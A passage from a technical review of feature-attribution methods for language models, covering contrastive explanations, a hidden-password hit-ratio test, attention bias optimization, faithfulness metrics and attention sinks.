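Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this approach to language models. They took the idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and other researchers had already applied it to text classifiers. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and gradient times input gives "from" the highest score. "From" rules out every verb form without "-ing", but it doesn't help to choose between verbs. When "barking" is compared with "crying", "dog" stands out, and when it is compared with "walking", "stop" does.

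They adapted three existing methods. The contrastive version of deletion, which they carry out by setting a token's embedding to zero, is

$$\bigl[q_a(x) - q_a(x_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[q_b(x) - q_b(x_{-i})\bigr]$$

where $q_a$ is the model's output for the actual token and $q_b$ its output for the foil. For the gradient methods, they take the slope of $q_a - q_b$. One version multiplies this slope by the token's embedding, and the other adds up the absolute values of its components.

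To test the scores on sentences where they knew which word should matter, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Here "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. They wrote rules to find the deciding word for 12 types of sentence pair, then checked how high each method ranked it in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores generally ranked it higher than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

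They also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. In all, the students made 4,000 guesses.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
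| Deletion | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive deletion | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The foil improved the guesses by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods, a small but statistically significant gain. For deletion, the share of explanations that the students rated useful rose by 18 points. So the contrastive maps raised the students' ratings far more than their ability to predict what the model would do.

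Using a foil also doesn't fix a poor scoring method. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, looked at a sentence in which GPT-2 has to choose between "has" and "have" to match the subject, "report". All three of Yin and Neubig's contrastive methods missed "report", and their results differed.

At each layer, their own method, ALTI-Logit, measures how much each position adds to the logit of the actual word minus the logit of the foil. It then divides that amount among the prompt tokens whose information has mixed into the position. Suppose one position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. If half of the information in the first and a quarter in the second come from "upon", then "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6. Across several small models, this method ranked the deciding words higher than the gradient and deletion methods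 did.

In both studies, a method scores well if it finds the word that should matter grammatically, but the model may not have used that word. Ferrando and colleagues left out two types of sentence for this reason. In "Many people have", for example, both "many" and "people" are plural, so a model could rely on either.

### Foils in chat models

These early tests used models that only continue a text. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied foils to the mistakes of chat models, mainly small versions of Qwen3. In one case, the user asks for a Japanese itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas, but the model writes one after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, a gradient method gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". With the same foil, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation,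 which passes the score backwards through the network using a special rule for each kind of component, gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

The researchers then masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 such failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with the better of the two propagation methods and 3.7 with the gradient method. This is stronger evidence than agreement with grammar because it shows how changing the input affects the output.

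Finding a foil was harder than using one. As a foil, Tan and colleagues wanted an alternative token that would have put the reply back on the right track. They looked first among the model's ten most probable tokens, then among a larger model's, and finally chose one by hand. After this search and other filters, they could use only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Most real prompts lack the obvious set of foils that "Say the word green" has.

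### Does the foil assume the answer?

Someone who chooses "blue" as the foil has already decided that the question of interest is which colour the model says. The verb then no longer scores highly, and the map looks sensible because that person knew what a sensible map would look like. On this view, the foil makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

The objection is right about the choice, but leaving out the foil doesn't avoid it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that the gradient of a log-probability already subtracts an average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. If we separate "green" from the other tokens, the gradient becomes

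$$\nabla \log p(\text{green}) = \bigl(1 - p(\text{green})\bigr)\Bigl(\nabla \ell_{\text{green}} - \overline{\nabla \ell}_{\text{others}}\Bigr)$$

where the bar marks the weighted average over all other tokens. An ordinary score is thus a contrast with whatever else the model might have said, and the likeliest alternatives count most. In the invented table, "The" is more than three times as likely as "blue" after the full prompt, so it has more than three times the weight. The ordinary score leans towards the contrast in which the verb matters.

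Even without a foil, the map depends on whether the analyst explains a token's logit, log-probability or probability. Nguyen compared the three using integrated gradients on 120 questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The rank correlations between the resulting orders of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

There is also some evidence that similar foils give similar maps. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by the maps they produced, and related words often fell into the same group. With "he" as the actual word, for example, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. So "red" would probably work as well as "blue" as the foil, but using "The" would change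 the question being asked.

This is a good argument for using a foil if the researcher reports it along with the score, but not for using the score as a general ranking. "Say" scores zero for choosing between colours, even though deleting it could ruin the reply.

### Why "the" and "with" need another explanation

Double dependence explains the scores of "say", "print" and "repeat", but not why LIME ranked "the" first in "Enter the word tomato", because the toy model ignores "the". With LIME's standard sampling and no distance weights, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives "say" and "green" 5/12 each in the four-word prompt, and "the" and "word" −1/12 each. Sampling error is unlikely to close that gap, because every sample that produces the answer contains "say" and only three in eight contain "the". If "the" ranks first, the real model's replies must depend on something besides "enter" and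 "tomato".

One possible explanation is that fragments such as "the tomato" or "enter word" are odd, and a model may react to them by asking what the user meant. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) discusses this problem. When an altered input is unlike anything in the training data, it is hard to tell whether a change in the output comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the input.

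Such reactions can push the output in one direction. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant parts of a medical scan made a model more likely to answer "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. LIME scores then partly reflect how the model responds to covered images in general. A chat model may have a similar default response to broken sentences, such as asking a clarifying question. "The" could then get a high score because it makes a fragment look enough like a sentence to avoid that default. GPT-4o mini still performed well when "the" was the only missing word, so the effect would have to come from fragments missing several words.

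Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder would help. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a mask token, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. But the 2021 paper uses a mask token as its example of something language models have not seen in training. The 2021 paper's view seems more convincing for ordinary chat models, which might treat the mask as a blank to fill in or as a typing error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to zero embeddings and padding, and uses a mask only because its model learned from masked text.

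The scoring method may also give certain words higher scores regardless of what the model does. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) calls this lexical bias and finds that the method whose explanations differ most from the others' is also the most biased. Its main illustration compares two gradient methods, so it is unclear how far the result applies to LIME.

A foil could help separate these explanations. If "the" matters because fragments without it confuse the model, removing it should make "tomato" and "potato" less likely by about the same factor. Running LIME on the difference between their log-probabilities should then give "the" a score near zero. If "the" still scored highest, confusion that affects both words equally could not be the reason.

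## A password hidden in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested prompts in which almost no word should matter to the answer, unlike a prompt as short as "Enter the word tomato", where almost any word could. They hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long passage about unrelated things, such as taking earplugs to an island off the coast of Maine. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat, tells the model to answer briefly, and the last lines ask for the password.

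Hagazin is an invented place, so the model has to find the password in the prompt. The researchers first checked that the model answered "Yin", then scored every prompt token for that one output token. Because finding the password takes no reasoning, they argue that the system prompt, the secret message and the question should receive the whole score. The hit ratio is the share that these parts actually receive:

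$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $R$ is the set of tokens in the system prompt, the message and the question. A perfect method would have a hit ratio of 1. The researchers placed the message at depths from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the text and averaged the results.

The experiment covered seven existing methods, including gradient times input and TokenSHAP. Of the other five, gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient, and attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Token distribution dynamics (TDD) translates the model's internal vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary. AtMan alters the attention that a token receives and measures the effect. AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns from deletions how much each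 set of attention weights should count.

The main model was Llama-2-7B. The table shows its hit ratios, in per cent, by prompt length in tokens. The last row is a new method that Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
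| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Attention bias optimization | 41.8 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 18.8 |

At 1,000 tokens, even the best existing method put almost 80 per cent of its score on irrelevant text. The tests with longer prompts used Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. At 10,000 tokens, the existing methods put between 94 and 99 per cent of the score on the irrelevant passage.

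An AT2 heat map for a 1,000-token prompt shows where some of that score went. The dark patches in the irrelevant passage include function words such as "the", "is" and "of", as well as punctuation and sentence breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods treat prominence in the attention structure as causal contribution. Frequent words and sentence boundaries attract attention whatever the question is, and the methods count that attention as importance.

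### Turning up the attention

Their remedy grew out of a second experiment, in which the passage contains three contradictory passwords: "Yin", then "Vin", then "Kin". The model favoured whichever came first. The researchers then raised the attention paid to the second message. For each of its tokens $j$, they added a bias $\alpha_j$ before softmax computes the attention weights at each receiving position $i$:

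$$L_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \alpha_j$$

A bias of 1 multiplies a token's weight by $e$, or about 2.7, relative to tokens without a bias, and a bias of 2 multiplies it by 7.4. As the bias increased from 1 to 2, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to 40 per cent, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

Attention bias optimization (ABO) runs this experiment in reverse. It starts from the answer and searches for the biases that favour it. Every prompt token gets one bias, which applies in all layers and in all the parallel attention operations within a layer. An optimiser then adjusts the biases to minimise

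$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the answer token, $p_\alpha$ is the model's probability with the biases in place, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more probable. The second charges a price for every high bias, so a token should keep one only if it helps enough. The strength of the charge, $\lambda$, was between 0.1 and 1.

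The learned biases are the scores. The scores exclude the model's original attention weights because these reflect position and sentence structure as well as relevance. Using separate biases for each layer and attention operation made the optimisation unstable without improving the scores.

ABO roughly doubled the best existing hit ratio at 1,000 tokens and nearly tripled it at 4,000. It also did well in other tests, including one in which the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. When only 5 per cent of the tokens remained, Qwen3-14B still answered 51.2 per cent of the questions correctly with ABO's scores, compared with 36.2 per cent with AT2's. When half of the tokens remained, the two methods were almost level, at 81.7 and 81.2 per cent.

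### What a summed share hides

When the irrelevant passage is 10,000 tokens long, ABO still gives it about 85 per cent of the total score. A long passage can receive most of the total even when the method ranks every token correctly. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 0.2 each and 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.01 each. The relevant tokens add up to 10 and the irrelevant ones to 100, so the hit ratio is 10/110, or 9 per cent. But each relevant token scores twenty times as high as each irrelevant one, so a heat map would show the message clearly.

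We can remove this dilution from the published results. The row for equal scores gives the proportion of tokens that are relevant, about 72 tokens in each Mistral prompt. If $h$ is a method's hit ratio and $n$ is that proportion, then the average relevant token scores

$$\frac{h}{1-h} \cdot \frac{1-n}{n}$$

times as much as the average irrelevant token. For Mistral-7B, this ratio moves in the opposite direction from the hit ratio:

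| Method | Hit ratio at 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio at 10,000 tokens | Score per token, relevant to irrelevant, at 1,000 | The same at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
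| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

With ten times as much text, every method separated the relevant tokens from the rest at least as well as before, on average. If AT2 had kept its ratio of 3.3, its hit ratio would have fallen to 2.3 per cent, less than half its actual score. So the claim that these methods get worse with longer prompts does not hold for Mistral. It holds better for Llama 2, where four of the six existing methods had a lower ratio at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The two gradient methods are poor at any length. In Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

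The hit ratio also depends on how large a method's high scores are relative to its low ones. If we square every score in the example above, the relevant tokens have 0.04 each and the irrelevant ones 0.0001, and the hit ratio rises from 9 to 67 per cent even though the ranking is the same. ABO's penalty pushes low biases lower, so some of its lead may come from this effect. The deletion test is better evidence for ABO because it uses only the ranking.

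Measures based on rank avoid both problems. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of key input tokens that appear among the top-scoring 10 per cent. It tested a form of layer-wise relevance propagation on Qwen3-8B, which had to find several items in a long text. When the model answered directly, the method recovered 26 per cent of the key tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning absorbed over 90 per cent of the score, and recovery fell to 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a random ranking. Dilution can't explain the fall in recovery, because the ranking excluded the model's own tokens.

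*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of measure on related retrieval tasks with the same model. Its own method compares the model's internal values with and without the text and divides the change in the reply's log-probability among the tokens. With two hidden items to find, this method recovered 67 per cent of the relevant tokens, while six other methods recovered 21 to 47 per cent. With eight items, it recovered 14 per cent, and the other six all did worse than a random ranking. The methods had to explain the whole reply, including the reasoning, which is harder than explaining a one-word password. But existing methods clearly miss relevant text, even by a measure that the length of the passage doesn't dilute.

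### When "the" outranks the password

Dilution also can't explain why a heat map shades "the" darkly, since the map shows each token's own score. If an irrelevant "the" scores higher than "Yin", the method has ranked the two tokens wrongly. This is a more serious problem than a low hit ratio, but there is less evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as general but illustrate it with one map from one method, and they don't report how often a function word outranks the words of the message.

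The hit ratio can't provide this number because it counts every token in the message, the question and the system prompt as a hit. A method that assigned its entire score to the "the" in "What is the password" would have a perfect hit ratio.

The proposed cause fits some of the seven methods better than others. Attention rollout, AtMan and AT2 use attention, so tokens that receive a lot of it could easily get high scores. TokenSHAP doesn't use attention weights. If it gives irrelevant words high scores, the reason may be sampling error, because it scores thousands of tokens from a limited number of shortened prompts.

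Some methods also favour certain tokens when no token is informative. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained two BERT-type classifiers on random sequences of 20 full stops and commas with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance level. An unbiased method should then have picked full stops as the most important token about as often as commas, and early positions about as often as late ones. With one of the classifiers, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the cause.

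Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers rather than the methods. A classifier that has learned nothing useful can still react more strongly to full stops than to commas, and an explanation that shows this would be accurate. But the six methods disagreed about the same classifiers, so at least some of the preferences must come from the methods. In a chat model, high scores for "the" and for sentence breaks could come from either the model or the method.

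### Does the passage really have no influence?

The hit ratio counts any score on the passage as an error because Zhang and colleagues assume that the passage has no causal influence on the answer. They checked that the model answered correctly, but the passage could still have affected the probability of that answer.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured this influence in a very similar task. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. Liu compared the probability of the correct code when the sentence stood alone and when it was surrounded by filler, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered the log-probability of the code by a median of 0.004, which reduces the probability by less than half a per cent.

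Filler of the same length that gave codes for other nouns, and sometimes a different code for the river, lowered the log-probability far more, by 4.76, which divides the probability by more than 100. Most of the drop came from sentences that contradicted the correct one. So the assumption that the filler has no influence seems close to true for an unrelated essay but false for the prompt with three passwords.

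This result doesn't hold for every model. In OLMo-2-1B, about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered the log-probability by 0.57, almost halving the probability. Liu's models for this task also had at most 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues could check their own models by deleting the passage and seeing whether the probability of "Yin" changes.

The effect of removing text also depends on whether it is deleted or hidden. Liu hid the neutral filler from the model's attention but kept the other tokens' positions unchanged, which left a long gap in the model's input. At 32,000 tokens, this lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, even though the filler did no harm when visible and deleting it had almost no effect. A method that hides many tokens at once could therefore give the passage a substantial score that correctly measures the effect of hiding it.

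Liu's attention measurements give some support to the idea that a token's share of attention is a poor guide to its influence. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the code's probability hardly changed until the sentence containing it had lost about half of the attention it received in a short prompt, and then performance collapsed. Other tokens can therefore attract a lot of attention without affecting the answer. This evidence is correlational, because Liu observed the attention but didn't change it.

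### Does a bias that changes the answer reveal its cause?

ABO's scores show how changing the attention biases can produce an answer, which may not be how the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues call the scores "causal by construction" because changing the biases changes the output. In the prompt with three passwords, the unaltered model answers "Yin". If we ran ABO with "Vin" as the target, it should give the second message high biases, which would correctly identify how to make the model say "Vin" but wouldn't explain its actual answer. Using the actual answer as the target avoids this mismatch, but the optimiser still searches for an efficient way to make that answer probable, which may differ from how the model reached it.

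De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, describe a similar problem they call hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They then searched for the smallest set of digits that preserved each answer. The search always returned a single digit, since a row with one 8 and no 1s still has more 8s than 1s. But the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s in the original row, or it couldn't have been so accurate.

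They solved this by training a second network, on many examples, to choose which tokens to hide. This network sees only the first network's internal state, so it can drop a digit only if that state shows the digit isn't needed. The second network gave equal scores to all the 8s and 1s and nothing to the other digits. ABO optimises each prompt separately and penalises high biases, so it could make the same error. The password test would be unlikely to reveal it, because only one sentence contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the biases across many prompts in future, although their reasons are speed and consistency.

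ABO's objective has another weakness. Softmax gives the same result if we subtract the same number from all its inputs, so lowering every bias equally reduces the penalty without changing the model's output. If every prompt token has a bias, the optimiser can keep doing this without distinguishing important tokens from unimportant ones. The final scores then depend partly on where the biases start and when the optimiser stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random values, stop after at most 50 to 200 steps, and acknowledge that the results vary between runs.

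The biases may also put the model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such states can activate pathways that natural inputs never use. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the place where a change works can tell us little about where the model normally performs the computation. The researchers used causal tracing, which restores parts of a model's internal state to find where it recalls a fact, and then edited the fact at different layers. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked.

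Zhang and colleagues' most striking demonstration has a similar limit. They took 50 school mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". Raising the attention to that word corrected 45 of them. But the researchers had chosen the words by hand, so the result shows that attention to a word can matter, not that ABO's scores find the right word. One of the published corrections is still wrong. In that problem, an employee earns 600 a month and receives three yearly rises of 10 per cent of the initial salary, which makes 780 a month or 9,360 a year. The model with the added bias answers 10,541.52.

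### Metrics that reward high scores

The hit ratio rewards a method for keeping its low scores very low. Huang and Chan found that two common faithfulness metrics have the opposite flaw. Both treat a token's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each token's embedding with that probability, replaces it with zeros otherwise, and is high if the output stays close to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability and is high if the output changes a lot.

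A method with higher scores overall therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the output changes less. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores beat all six existing methods in the comparison. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

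Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.42 but keeps their order. Because fewer words would be kept, squaring would lower a method's score on the uncorrected sufficiency metric, although it raised the hit ratio in the password example.

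After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both models that Huang and Chan tested. But in one of the models, random scores still beat raw attention weights and two methods that alter the input on comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods misorder the most important words.

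## Attention that collects on the first token and on template markers

In the password test, an attention-based method shaded function words and sentence breaks darkly. Most language models give even more attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink.

### A large weight on an almost empty vector

Researchers call each of the parallel attention operations in a layer a head. At position $i$, a head multiplies the value vector $v_j$ of each position it can read, which holds the information that position passes on, by its attention weight $a_{ij}$ and adds up the results:

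$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The weights come from a softmax over the matches $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, so they sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. For example, "Say the word green" has no brackets, but a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones must still distribute all its attention across the tokens. During training, such heads learn to put most of their attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing.

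Suppose a head reads three tokens, with matches of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are 16, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. To keep the sum simple, let the value vectors all point in the same direction:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| "green" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.300 |
| "word" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |

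The start marker has more than five times the weight of "green", but "green" contributes almost 19 times as much. An attention map shows only the weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector would correct the map for this head.

### How much attention the first token gets

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the effect. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. In one model, it received 46.7 per cent of attention averaged over layers, and 83 per cent in layer 21. The first two layers of Llama-2-7B instead attend mostly to recent tokens. Full stops, newlines and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

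The best evidence that softmax is responsible comes from models that researchers built differently. One design multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, so a head can switch itself off without a sink. With gates, the first token's average share fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Another design adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

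With gates, all the attention weights can be close to zero when nothing matches. This reduced the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 already use gates, so their attention maps should show much less attention collecting on the first token.

### How GPT-2 picks the first position

Softmax explains why a head needs somewhere to put spare attention, but not how it finds the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the smallest GPT-2 model. In GPT-2, the query vector of a receiving position is the sum of a part $\tilde q_i$ that depends on the text and a fixed part $b$. The match is therefore

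$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The term $b \cdot k_j$ is the same for every receiving position, and it is unusually large for the first token. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token's embedding to encode its position. The first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with extremely large values in three coordinates, and the heads' key parameters map these values to a key that aligns with $b$. Every later position therefore has a high match with the first token, regardless of what either token means.

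The researchers checked this account by changing one component at a time in 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first position. Evenly spread attention would give that position a weight of about 0.03.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
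| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Set $b$ to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key parameters for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key parameters for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Erasing the word made almost no difference to the sink, but changing the word's position vector nearly removed it. This affects the named-word test, where many prompts begin with the command verb. If GPT-2 receives "Say the word green" without a start marker, an attention map will shade "Say" darkly because it comes first, and it would do the same for "Green" in "Green is the word to say".

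Some models have no $b$ or no position vectors and still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

The first token's causal influence also depends heavily on the intervention. Setting its embedding to zero leaves the sink in place. Deleting "Say" moves "the" into the first position, where it should become the new sink. Hiding the first token from all later positions removes the sink altogether, which can severely damage performance. Su and colleagues report that programs that drop old tokens from memory during long texts have to keep the first few, or performance collapses. So even if hiding "Say" had a very large effect, we would learn little about the word itself.

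### The end marker in a translation model

Attention sinks can also occur at tokens after the first. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) studies NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The model encodes the whole source sentence, then attends to the source tokens as it generates each word of the translation. Researchers often use the attention weights to see which source word corresponds to which translated word.

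The study used 1,000 English sentences and their translations into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Tokens without content received 83 to 91 per cent of the attention, and nearly all of this went to the marker at the end of the source sentence. Language tags, which identify the languages for the model, received only 1.5 to 2 per cent, and punctuation received 2.5 to 3.4 per cent. Later, the paper gives the language tag's share as 40 to 45 per cent, which contradicts these figures. With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content words received slightly more attention, but still only 17 to 20 per cent.

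Mutisya and Mugane then removed the markers, tags and punctuation and rescaled the remaining weights:

$$a_j^{*} = \frac{a_j m_j}{\sum_n a_n m_n}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a content token and 0 for any other. They compared the attention with a perfectly even spread, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity rose from 36.7 to 70.7 per cent. This was when the model received the correct translation so far at each step. When it had to continue from its own words, the similarity rose from 28.7 to 53.8 per cent, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points. Filtering can clearly change the conclusions that researchers draw from attention.

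But the rise doesn't show that the filtered weights are better explanations, because removing the highest peak usually makes the remaining weights more even. The study also didn't delete source words to see whether the translation changed. Some of its other filtered results look doubtful because it reports entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits, while the maximum entropy for 22 tokens, the average sentence length, is about 4.5 bits.

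Mutisya and Mugane treat the end marker as a place where the model puts spare attention, but they did not measure its value vectors. In NLLB-200, the end marker can take in information from the whole source sentence before the translation begins, so some of the attention it receives could be attention to a summary of the sentence.

### Does a sink carry information?

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) argue in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* that even a sink with a small value vector is useful. They studied models that process video, sound and text together. If sinks only absorbed spare attention, removing a head that mostly attends to one should do little harm. They removed such heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time, with mixed results. Two heads had similar sink scores, 0.76 and 0.78, but removing the first improved the overall result by 1.36 per cent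 and removing the second worsened it by 3.91 per cent.

They also set the largest coordinate of the sink's key vector to zero, which almost eliminated the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one video test and, for a second model, SALMONN2+, from 51.7 to 37.8 per cent on another.

Neither experiment rules out the simpler explanation. In the three-token example, removing the head would also remove the contribution from "green", so any harm may not come from losing the sink. If a sink disappears, its attention has to go to other tokens, so heads that had been adding almost nothing start adding unwanted information. This could lower accuracy even if the sink itself was empty.

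In a third, more direct experiment, Yoo and colleagues turned the heads' outputs at other positions towards the sink's value vector, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on three tests. The gains are small, but they suggest that the vector's direction has some use. Yoo and colleagues describe it as a global signal that the model adds at every position.

Su and colleagues' survey helps reconcile the two views. The sink's total contribution is nearly the same at every position and for every input, so it acts like a constant. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit constant of this kind, the sink disappeared. A model may need such a constant to work at all, but the constant can't explain why the model said "green" rather than "blue".

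The first token's internal state should be nearly constant across prompts, because each position in a chat model attends only to itself and earlier positions, and nothing comes before the first. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the internal state of this token, the start marker, barely varies between inputs. They then let the marker attend to the whole prompt at a single layer. They could identify the prompt, out of 500, from the marker's new state up to 68 per cent of the time in one model and up to 97 per cent in another, compared with 0.2 per cent by guessing.

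After this change, later positions also attended less to the marker and more to the content of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the marker's share of attention fell by only 2 percentage points, but average accuracy on four text benchmarks was 3.6 points higher than with the next-best method. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell by 52 points, but the corresponding gain on image benchmarks was only 1.4 points. Although the different benchmarks make the comparison imperfect, the size of the shift in attention was a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy.

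These findings apply to the first token, but not to the whole chat template. The marker that closes the user's message comes after the prompt and can attend to all of it, so it can carry information about "green".

### What remains of an older dispute

Researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a prediction before chat models existed. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that it often doesn't. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises one of their main arguments, that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can be one explanation without being the only one. But this research mostly concerned models that classify texts, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits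 of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out.

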